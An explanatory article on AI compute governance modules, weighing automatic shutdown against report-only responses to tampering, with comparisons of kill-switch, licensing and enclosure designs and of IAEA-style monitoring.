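# Shut down or report: how an AI compute governance module should respond to tampering

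## What is a governance module, and what must it decide when something goes wrong?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A typical example is the graphics processor (GPU) used in large data centres. Leading models need many accelerators. Meta, for example, trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of them (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Because very few companies can make these chips, several researchers have proposed governing advanced AI through the hardware, much as nuclear agreements control nuclear material.

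A governance module is a sealed device, attached to accelerators or built into them, that checks their use against agreed rules. A rule might cap the computation that goes into any single model, or require a licence for very large training runs. The module's designers have to decide what it does when the seal breaks or the software finds a violation. It could halt the accelerators without waiting for anyone's decision, or it could record the event, notify the people in charge and leave the accelerators running while those people investigate.

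### Why rival states might want one

Governments in a technological race have little reason to slow down on a rival's word. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* why a rival's promise is hard to check. Inspectors would need to see what its data centres compute and how, which would expose national security secrets and might speed up the race by spreading the technology. An inspector whom both sides trusted could look at everything and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Petrie and colleagues think the major powers would struggle to find or create such an inspector, so they propose using hardware instead, which they call "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a co-author, came up with the original concept, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three reports that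 set it out in 2025. FlexHEG was still a design at that point. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a mechanism for pausing large training runs worldwide, expected it to need several years of research.

The host, the company or state that houses the accelerators, cannot be the one to control the device because it is the party under inspection. It also has physical access to the device and plenty of time to tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed. They think a state could put hundreds of specialists on a comparable deception.

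Control by the chip vendor has the advantage that accelerators already ship with some security features. But Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features inside the chip. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), give commercial reasons for the distrust: chipmakers rush to market, they design against milder threats than a hostile state, and their customers are poorly placed to judge how secure the chips are. The distrust is also political. Observers have speculated that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie think a flaw in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot.

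The worry grows if the device can stop accelerators as well as observe them. Aarne and Petrie would consider letting two rival blocs build the protective enclosures for each other's chips, since each would have a strong reason to build them well. They would not let the blocs build each other's processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the processor and use it to restrict the other's accelerators. They prefer open designs that anyone can audit, joint design from scratch with a stated justification for every choice, and duplication. Under duplication, each bloc builds its own processor to a common specification, and all data pass through both. The device could lock down if their outputs differ, before anyone has determined which processor is wrong.

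### What the module consists of

In the flexHEG design, one of the module's two parts is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can access the data and instructions passing in both directions. It also holds a private cryptographic key. A signature made with that key shows other parties that a statement came from this device and that nobody has altered it since.

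Petrie and colleagues describe how a set of these processors could count the computation used to produce a model. Each processor counts the floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training computation) that went into an intermediate result, and attaches a signed receipt when it sends the result to the next device. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations, the receipts add up to X + Y + Z. The processors can reduce this to a single claim that the total is less than an agreed limit L. The verifier learns that the claim is true without learning X, Y or Z.

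The same count can also be used to stop a training run. Petrie and colleagues distinguish verification, in which the owner uses the processor to prove claims to others, from enforced rules, under which the processor blocks any operation that would take a training run past the limit. The difference lies largely in the processor's firmware (its built-in software), and whoever controls updates can change it. A module that at first only reports could therefore later be given the power to halt accelerators.

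The secure enclosure is the physical barrier around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Without it, an owner with good tools could reset the counter, or steal the signing key and forge receipts. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of interference for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive enclosure also has sensors that trigger an automatic action when they detect interference. One such sensor is a fine conductor running through the wall, whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it. An enclosure could hold a single chip or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop, though an attacker then needs to defeat only one enclosure to reach many accelerators. If a larger enclosure halts everything inside it on a breach, a single alarm also stops many accelerators.

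*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim version of the proposal, had any detected tampering erase the secret data and destroy the accelerator. The 2025 version keeps the erasure but makes the destruction optional. Erasure alone is serious. The accelerator may still be able to compute, but it can no longer sign anything, so other parties have no reason to accept claims about what it does. The 2025 design also separates the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The sensors in the wall and the guarantee processor's software can therefore each stop an accelerator independently.

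### Broken seals, rule violations and silence

It is tempting to treat "something went wrong" as one event, but the module can have three quite different grounds for alarm.

A seal counts as broken when the conductor in the enclosure wall loses continuity or the temperature inside changes faster than it should. A working sensor gives good evidence that something happened but not why, because a technician's slip and an intruder's drill can produce the same reading. The typical mistake is therefore a false alarm, set off by an innocent cause or a faulty sensor. Sensors can also miss a skilled attack, and Petrie and Aarne concede that nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. Such mistakes would mostly affect one enclosure at a time, since each has its own wall and sensors. A broken seal also leaves no time for consultation, because the response has to come before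 the attacker reaches the keys. Petrie and Aarne put the reaction time of active sensors at close to a millisecond.

The guarantee processor has to infer a rule violation, such as a prohibited training run, from operation counts, memory contents and network traffic, because no sensor detects one directly. Petrie and Aarne point out that an accelerator viewed on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the larger job is. So the software can flag permitted work as forbidden or let forbidden work through. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by splitting a large training run into many smaller ones that each stay under the cap. Petrie and colleagues describe another method, in which a developer trains the specialised sub-networks of one large system as if each were a complete model.

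A module cannot detect some distinctions from activity on the chip. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that when an AI model searches a program for security holes, the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair them or to break in. Better engineering of the module would not remove that limit. Modules that run the same software also share its flaws. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that found a flaw in the logic could exploit it across its entire fleet of accelerators. Similarly, a bug that misclassifies one kind of legitimate work would do so in every data centre that does that work, possibly on the same day.

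Silence is the hardest of these to interpret. A module that has lost its keys cannot send a credible alarm, and an intruder may cut the cable before the module tries to send one. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that every accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, which engineers call a heartbeat, and that people should investigate any accelerator that fails to send it on schedule. Heartbeats are useful because their absence is difficult to hide, but a power cut, a failed network card and a theft all look the same from outside.

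Messages to the accelerator can also fail to arrive. Petrie and colleagues observe that an accelerator's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a command to stop. They conclude that the only dependable way to shut it down remotely is to require a signed, time-limited operating licence, so that the accelerator stops working unless the licence is renewed. Their design can treat software updates in the same way, so that a guarantee processor blocks the chip after, say, three months without an update. A missing licence or update therefore stops the chip directly, whereas a missing heartbeat only prompts someone to investigate. The cause may be innocent, such as an office far from the data centre failing to issue the licence on time.

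### Two responses, and whose safety they protect

In a fail-safe shutdown, the module automatically halts the accelerators when one of these triggers occurs. In a report-only design, it records and reports the event while the accelerators keep running, and people decide what to do. A designer can choose different responses for different triggers. For example, a module could erase its keys when the seal breaks, log a suspected rule violation for human review, and leave people to follow up a missed heartbeat by telephone.

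Petrie and Aarne say the choice depends on what the parties want from the device. To verify past conduct, they argue, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. To guarantee future conduct, the enclosure must be able to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker gets around the rules. This is because a cheat may be covert or overt. A covert cheat wants to stay inside the agreement and keep its benefits, so it has reason to fear a broken seal that inspectors will find using methods adapted from nuclear monitoring, such as seals and cameras. An overt cheat has already decided to leave, so the other parties would learn from a record of the broken seal only what they are about to learn anyway, while the accelerators carry on with the forbidden work.

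The 2024 interim report adds the consideration that seems to me weightiest on the side of shutdown.

Petrie and colleagues wrote there that a violation might have consequences nobody could recover from, or might leave no one able to punish it. A report after such an event is of little use. But the 2025 version of the proposal concedes that enforcement lets whoever sets the rules very easily exert great power over the use of the devices, whereas modules that only verify give states no new coercive power.

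The word "fail-safe" obscures who is being protected. Locksmiths call an electric lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power fails, so that people can get out of a burning building, and "fail-secure" if it stays shut, which protects what is behind the door. A halted accelerator is like the fail-secure lock. It protects the other parties to the agreement, because it can't contribute to a forbidden training run.

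Shutting down a tampered accelerator may be quite unsafe for a hospital that relies on it to read scans. The module cannot exempt the hospital on its own because, according to Petrie and colleagues, the hardware cannot verify who actually benefits from a workload. Someone would have to identify the hospital's work and exempt it beforehand. Under a report-only response, the scans continue, but the person who broke the seal can also carry on with whatever they intended to do.

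### Where the proposals stand

The people who have drafted rules for AI hardware do not agree on whether to include an off-switch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and marked which policies each one contains. Four include kill switches:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues
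- *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre
- the survey of verification methods by Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*

The other four do not:

- the pause proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues
- *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues
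- *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues
- *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues

The even split may overstate opposition to kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only half of the eight are complete agreements; the rest study verification. Three of the four complete agreements have a kill switch, but only one of the four verification studies does (Scher and Thiergart's). A paper about detecting violations may leave one out because it falls outside the paper's subject.

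Only one complete agreement has no mark, and it is a borderline case. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that automatically halts a training run about to exceed its limit and, in some configurations, disables itself if it suspects tampering. Another reader could reasonably have counted that as a kill switch, although Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knew what the proposal intended. The taxonomy also lists offline licensing, under which a chip stops when its permission runs out, as a separate policy. If licences count as a way of stopping accelerators, the proposals by Al Ramiah and by Harack join the first group, bringing the count to six of eight.

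The label "kill switch" also does not specify who or what operates the switch. In the draft treaty, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, the parties power off hardware where verification cannot provide assurance, then keep checking that it stays off. This differs greatly from an enclosure that automatically destroys its contents at the first abnormal reading. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that do not yet work. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, leaving open what response should follow a violation and what that response would need in order to deter one.

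## How would a module stop an accelerator, and could it be restarted?

For a sealed accelerator to shut down automatically when someone breaks in, a sensor has to detect the intrusion, a circuit has to classify the reading as serious, and then something has to stop the chip. These steps must work even if the intruder has already cut the power. A shutdown for breaking a rule doesn't need the sensor, because software on the guarantee processor triggers it. Whether anyone can restart the accelerator afterwards depends mostly on how the module stopped it, since some methods pause the chip and others burn it out.

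### Sensing a break-in

The fine conductor in the enclosure wall usually forms a mesh, which runs back and forth so closely that a drill could hardly miss it. A circuit can monitor the mesh's capacitance (its ability to store charge) as well as its resistance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes a method in which a transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves and a receiver measures how they reflect. Opening the enclosure or inserting a tool changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one such prototype have so far used only metal probes.

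An attacker can disrupt a circuit without breaching the enclosure wall, either by aiming a laser at it from a distance or by briefly disturbing the power supply. The power disturbance may make a processor skip a security check. Petrie and Aarne therefore add sensors for radiation, laser light, temperature and sudden voltage changes. They would spread these around the enclosure and let each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not disable them all by defeating one central circuit. But one faulty sensor could then stop an accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that different detectors could check one another as well as trigger one another, which might filter out a stray reading but would take some of the little time available.

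The sensors also need power when the accelerator has none. Petrie and Aarne would use a battery inside or outside the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues consider keeping the device powered even during shipment, as hauliers do with refrigerated goods. The designer then has to decide whether the module should treat a flat battery as tampering. If it does, an accelerator left too long in a warehouse could lose its keys, but if it doesn't, an intruder can wait for the battery to run out and then open the enclosure undetected.

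The circuit that responds to a broken seal is separate from the guarantee processor and deliberately simple. It compares the readings with limits the designers set in advance, and acts without human review if the readings fall outside them. There is more room for deliberation about rule violations, and Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that one faulty processor could not halt the accelerator by itself.

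Most of this technology already exists for another purpose. Banks and governments keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that erase their contents if someone opens them. When Petrie and Aarne surveyed the field in 2025, four devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. They knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

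Accelerators are much harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which must escape through the enclosure wall without leaving openings for tools. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that offers no straight path into the enclosure. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. O'Gara and colleagues caution that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips, so the good record of security modules is only weak evidence that these methods would protect accelerators.

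### Enclosures that generate their own key

Another design needs no battery because it keeps no cryptographic key in memory while the device is off. It derives the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of the small, random differences that manufacturing leaves in every object. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) deals with enclosures whose mesh serves as the PUF. At start-up, a circuit measures tiny capacitance differences across the mesh and derives a key that decrypts the device's other secrets. Drilling through the wall changes the capacitances, so the circuit can no longer derive the right key and the secrets stay unreadable.

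While the device is running, the key is in memory, so an enclosure that detected damage only the next time it measured its key could respond too late. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving a key from an enclosure might take seconds, whereas active sensors can react in close to a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues describe a circuit that avoids this problem by monitoring the mesh continuously once it has derived the key, and deleting the key if the readings change. The enclosure then needs no battery when it is off and can still respond quickly when it is on.

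The first of two remaining problems is that capacitance varies with the surroundings as well as with tampering. *The Wiretap Channel* calls the need to detect attacks while tolerating such changes a "dilemma". This problem is probably worse around a chip that produces a kilowatt of heat than around a small security module. If the tolerance is too narrow, a change in the weather could set off a false alarm and erase the accelerator's secrets.

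The other problem is that losing a key stops an accelerator from computing only if the key protects something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware or the coefficients the manufacturer tuned for it. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this protection would hold back a sophisticated adversary, who would need to obtain the firmware only once, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, to use it on every device. An enclosure PUF is therefore better at protecting an accelerator's identity than at switching it off.

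### Pausing the chip or destroying it

The mildest response to an alarm is to erase keys, which engineers call zeroisation. The effect depends on which key the module erases. Erasing the signing key only stops the accelerator from proving what it does, while erasing a key it needs to start up prevents it from running at all. O'Gara and colleagues mention a variant that deletes the calibration values for the chip's input and output connections.

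In principle, a manufacturer with copies of the missing data could inspect the accelerator and restore it. The method's weakness is that anyone else who obtained those copies could also restore it.

An interlock stops the accelerator without erasing anything. Petrie and Aarne use the word for a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor stops the chip by blocking this path and restarts it by reopening the path. If the interlock fails, the data stop too, whereas the accelerator would keep running if a monitor attached beside the path failed.

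The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between an Nvidia H100 and its memory, which they put at about 3 terabytes a second, would take roughly 11% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting NVLink, which connects nearby accelerators and carries 900 gigabytes a second, would take roughly 3%. Encrypting the connection that leads towards the wider network, which carries 128 gigabytes a second, would take roughly 0.5%. Designers therefore have a reason to put the interlock on the outer connection, where the overhead is lowest. But an accelerator that has lost only its network connection still has whatever is in its memory, and may be able to keep working on that for a while.

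The destructive methods leave no such gap. One is to charge large capacitors during normal operation and, when an alarm occurs, discharge them through critical parts of the chip in a surge the circuits can't withstand. This needs no change to the main chip, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for existing accelerators.

Antifuses have to be built into the chip from the start. An antifuse is an open connection that a high voltage permanently closes. Chips already use them as memory that can be written only once. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands or millions of them spread through an accelerator that works only if they hold a particular pattern. An alarm would close many of them at once and ruin the pattern.

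The most experimental proposal is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles that a small electrical pulse can ignite. The heat destroys the circuits underneath. O'Gara and colleagues also list releasing acid onto the silicon and using a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

All of these methods need stored energy when the alarm goes off, so a dead battery can disable the response as well as the sensors. They are also irreversible, both for an intruder and for an operator whose technician triggered them by mistake. Permanent damage is most useful against someone who cheats openly, who could otherwise take their time repairing the accelerators. Against someone who cheats secretly, erasing the signing key may achieve nearly as much, because the missing heartbeat would raise suspicion.

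### Licences that run out

The methods above all need a trigger, whereas an operating licence stops the chip by default. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), James Petrie, later the lead author of the flexHEG overview, proposed a simple version that needs no new hardware. His aim was to make smuggled and stolen chips useless.

Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence and checks that it names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence already used, grants a reasonable number of cycles, and has a genuine signature. The firmware then records the serial number, adds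 the cycles to the chip's allowance and starts counting down. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip does no computation until the owner supplies one, though a designer could make the chip slow down instead.

This kind of halt damages nothing, and a valid licence file ends it. The owner can load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions, but could then keep working for some time after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before granting new licences, regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old ones.

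The length of a licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop a chip. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner whose licences last three months could ignore a new rule for three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but create more work for operators, especially those who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet for security. For these operators, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, one-way links that would let licences in but no data out.

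Petrie estimated that a firmware-only demonstration would take three months to develop and a sturdier version six, though he acknowledged that he lacked the details needed for an accurate estimate. He reasoned that the procedure is relatively simple, and probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining restrictions Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. The H100 seems to have the security features the design relies on, since Nvidia says publicly that the chip checks its firmware's signature and rejects outdated versions. Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

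Intel On Demand, a similar commercial system, locks certain functions of a processor until the customer buys a licence. It shows that manufacturers can build such locks and that some customers will accept them. It is weaker evidence of how well a lock would hold against a state, which would have far more reason to break it than a company trying to save money on processor features.

The main methods differ as follows:

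| Means of stopping | Speed | Can the chip run again? | Fit to existing chips | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys | Almost immediate after an alarm | Yes, if someone can restore the missing data | Possible with an added enclosure | Built for security modules, largely untested on accelerators |
| Withholding data at an interlock | Almost immediate, though work in memory may continue | Yes | Possible, for example by replacing the network card | Proposed |
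| Over-voltage from capacitors | Almost immediate after an alarm | No | Possible without changing the main chip | Proposed |
| Antifuse bits | Almost immediate after an alarm | No | New chips only | Antifuse memory built, use as an off-switch proposed |
| Reactive material on the chip | Almost immediate after an alarm | No | Uncertain, as it needs access to the chip's surface | Experimental |
| Expiry of an operating licence | Days to months | Yes, with a new licence | Possible by firmware update if the manufacturer cooperates | Proposed, with a commercial relative |

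No single method can both stop an existing accelerator quickly and let it restart reliably. The interlock comes closest, but someone has to prevent the owner from wiring around it.

### An off-switch spread through the chip

If an accelerator relies on a single licence check in firmware, an attacker who defeats that check can use the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each accelerator. Each block would control a simple piece of logic that the chip cannot work without. That logic might add numbers, or it might route packets of data, sending them left if the first digit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1.

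The blocks work independently, and each goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number intended for a single use. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner sends them to whoever authorises its use.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
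4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is a fixed part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block disables its logic again.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence, because each licence works only with the nonce it was issued for. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 values. If a million chips with a thousand blocks each received two licences per block every day for five years, the total would be about 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched an old one would be roughly 1 in 10^26. Petrie's own total is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error, but the conclusion is the same.

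The blocks take up little space on the chip. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, so at four transistors per gate, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The public key is not secret, so a thief would gain nothing by examining the chip under a microscope.

Petrie argues that this arrangement reverses the attacker's usual advantage of having to succeed only once. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the adjacent logic, and then repeat the work on every chip. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none, so that a mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip. Ansari sees a weakness in this layout because the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof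 boundary around them. Such a boundary would be compatible with Petrie's design, and he lists secure enclosures among the extra protections.

To restart a chip whose allowance has run out, the block generates a new nonce and the authoriser signs a new licence. The procedure is simple, but it depends on someone outside the data centre being able and willing to sign (who should hold that power is a political question). Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken network link, with satellite connections or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, every accelerator in the data centre would need a new licence before it could work again, even if its old one had days left to run. If a storm brought down both the power lines and the network, the data centre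 could stay idle long after the electricity returned.

The chips also depend on the signing keys. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A flaw in the blocks could stop lawful work too, but he thinks chip designers can manage that risk as they do with the many other components they integrate.

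The embedded off-switch has no sensor for tampering with an enclosure and does not examine what the chip is computing. Petrie leaves licences for particular workloads to future research. If a developer broke a rule, someone else would have to find out and decline to renew the licence, and the chip would stop only when its allowance ran out. The off-switch is therefore a poor response to a violation that could do harm within hours. It is a strong response to theft, because a stolen accelerator needs renewals for as long as the thief uses it.

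Such hardware would also arrive slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work, assuming the world's stock of chips keeps growing as fast as it has.

### What a module added from outside can control

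That delay is the main argument for retrofitting, or attaching a governance module to accelerators that have already left the factory. Petrie and Aarne consider putting it in a spare expansion slot, the replaceable server-management module, or the network card. They favour the network card because it lies on the path between servers and because operators already replace it with other makes. Amazon, for instance, uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers.

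A module in the network card can control traffic between servers. Cutting that traffic would stop a frontier training run, which needs thousands of accelerators working together, but smaller jobs could continue. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink through their own switches, bypassing the network cards. A module that covered only the links between racks would therefore leave a powerful cluster working inside each one. It would also leave the servers connected to storage and the internet, which they reach over a separate network.

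A module could also control the power supply. Cutting the power stops everything at once, and the operator can restart the machines later but may lose unsaved work. This works only if the electricity has to pass through the module, so the enclosure needs to cover the power supply as well.

An external module can pass on licences or withhold them, but the accelerator's own firmware has to enforce them. That firmware runs only if the manufacturer has signed it. A government that wanted to add licensing to Nvidia accelerators would therefore need Nvidia's help, however good its own module was. If it got that help, each new licence could depend on auditors having received evidence that the accelerator had followed the rules, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. This would combine reporting with stopping, because an owner who withheld the evidence would eventually lose the use of the accelerator.

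An external module cannot act inside the chip, so it cannot trigger antifuses that the designers never included or block an addition between two values already on the silicon. Its ability to monitor the chip is also limited. A module in the server's management slot would be easy to install, but it sits away from the main data path, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker might feed it false readings. Nvidia allows other devices to read an accelerator's memory directly, but in 2025 its confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data while the chip processes it, blocked that access.

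Accelerators have few features that a module could use. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging or hardware-level oversight. The chip counts its own operations and data transfers, but Ansari says that Nvidia designed those counters for debugging and that anyone who can use the firmware interface can access them. The counters would therefore suit a cooperative cloud provider better than a suspicious rival.

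Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. Their report mentions an existing prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption in detail and isn't a way to stop it. In April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG and embedded off-switches "requires R&D", the same as hardware licensing. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap begins with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think engineers could deploy within one to three years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models from theft. A module that records a break-in is therefore likely to be available well before one that can respond by disabling the accelerator.

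### How well the enclosure would hold

A retrofitted module depends on its enclosure more than an embedded one does, because little else ties it to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne concede that nation-state attackers can likely compromise even today's best enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

A spy who wants to copy a model may need to open only one enclosure, but a state that wants to free its whole fleet from a licensing system has to open thousands or even millions, with a method that rarely ruins the accelerator inside. An enclosure that wouldn't stop the spy may therefore still be good enough against the state. Similarly, Petrie's off-switch is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars to spend from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. He treats a hostile state as a more ambitious case.

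Ansari concludes that designers should aim for reliable evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than an enclosure that nobody can open. Destructive responses add something to such evidence, because the attacker loses an accelerator with every failed attempt to break in. But an attacker who gets past the sensors unnoticed triggers neither a shutdown nor a report, and a state could accept the loss of many accelerators while learning how to do this.

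## What does a report-only module need in order to work?

A module that only reports does not need capacitors, antifuses or operating licences, but it depends much more on people. Someone outside the data centre has to receive the record and believe it, send inspectors, reach a finding that the other parties accept, and act on it.

### From a log entry to a finding

The record starts as a log on the module, and the owner must not be able to edit that log. Even if the module signs every entry, the owner could delete one or send an old one again. Engineers usually prevent this by numbering the entries and including in each one a hash of the entry before it, which is a short value that changes completely if even one character of that earlier entry changes. An owner who deleted entry 41 would have to alter entry 42 to match, and could not sign the altered version without the module's key.

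The owner could still delete entries from the end of the log, so the module needs to keep sending its latest hash to the other parties. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya raises the possibility that monitoring devices could sign a running summary of everything they have sent. If the owner intercepted some of the messages, the next summary would not match what the other parties had received.

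A report-only module still needs one automatic response, which is for the enclosure to erase the signing key when it detects a break-in. Otherwise an intruder could take the key and send "all is well" messages indefinitely while the accelerators did forbidden work.

Sensor readings are also hard to interpret without other evidence of what happened in the room. Because seals and enclosures may not hold against a state, Cankaya would also have cameras, sensors or guards monitor the building continuously. They would record who enters, which devices people touch, and whether anyone moves the monitoring equipment's cables. Inspectors would examine a random selection of the seals and monitoring equipment from time to time. If the mesh in an enclosure breaks just as the footage shows a technician dropping a server, the parties can probably settle the matter that day.

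Many cases would be harder because a failed check doesn't show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the parties dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, cheaters will always have an excuse, but if they treat every bug as a violation, false accusations will wreck the agreement. He wants the parties to learn from testing which errors are common, and to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends in a verdict of error or malice.

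He does not specify what that procedure should contain. A state that profits from the ambiguity could refuse the next stage, so the agreement would have to count refusal as a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, provides a precedent. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea (the DPRK) refused a special inspection that the agency had requested in February 1993. On 1 April the agency's board declared North Korea non-compliant and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

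### When the heartbeats stop

Someone who opens the enclosure can usually cut the network cable too, so the parties have to respond to missing heartbeats as well as to reports of tampering. Each heartbeat needs a sequence number or a random value that the other parties have just sent, because the owner could record and replay a heartbeat if they were all identical. The parties also have to agree how long heartbeats may be missing before the owner must explain why, and what happens if the owner doesn't.

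Others should be able to check the explanation. If only the network failed, the module will have kept logging, and it can send the missing entries once the link returns. If their hashes follow on from the last one the other parties received, the enclosure probably stayed shut. If the module has lost its key, the log cannot continue, and an inspector will have to look at the enclosure.

In a large cluster, modules would often stop reporting for reasons other than tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. Some of these failures would leave the module working, but power cuts and maintenance would also interrupt reports.

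An operator could hide stolen accelerators among genuine failures. Suppose it removed five working accelerators a day and reported them as broken. If failures occur independently, the daily count typically varies by about ten, so 101 failures instead of the expected 96 would look ordinary. After a year the operator would have 1,825 accelerators for a secret project. The year's reported failures would then exceed the expected 35,040 by nearly ten times the typical variation in a yearly total, which is easy to spot if everyone agrees on the honest failure rate. For a new model of accelerator, nobody would know that rate yet. Asking to see the accelerators reported as broken would be a quicker check.

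The more accelerators stop reporting, the less time the parties can wait for an explanation. One accelerator that is silent for a week could contribute 168 GPU-hours to a forbidden training run. A cluster of 200,000 could contribute almost 34 million in the same week, well over the roughly 21 million covered by the Llama 3 records (54 days on 16,384 GPUs). A one-week deadline is therefore quite safe for a single accelerator but far too long for a data centre that stops reporting, whose owner should have to explain within hours.

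The link that carries these messages also needs more design work. Cankaya asks where the receiving end should be, and considers putting it near the owner's facility or even inside it. He also leaves open which alarm channel would be secure enough when the devices of two parties that distrust each other disagree.

### What the IAEA does about a broken seal

The IAEA already runs a reporting system of this kind for nuclear material, using seals, cameras and remote monitoring that cannot switch off a reactor. The agency says its checks, called safeguards, cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. The American Nuclear Society lists 1,563 surveillance cameras and 137 facilities that the agency monitors remotely.

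Seals and cameras support what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". Once inspectors have measured nuclear material and sealed it, an intact seal gives them good reason to believe that it is all still there. If the seal breaks, they lose that assurance. The agency treats the break as an anomaly, not as proof that the state has diverted material, and investigates by measuring the material again and restoring the seal.

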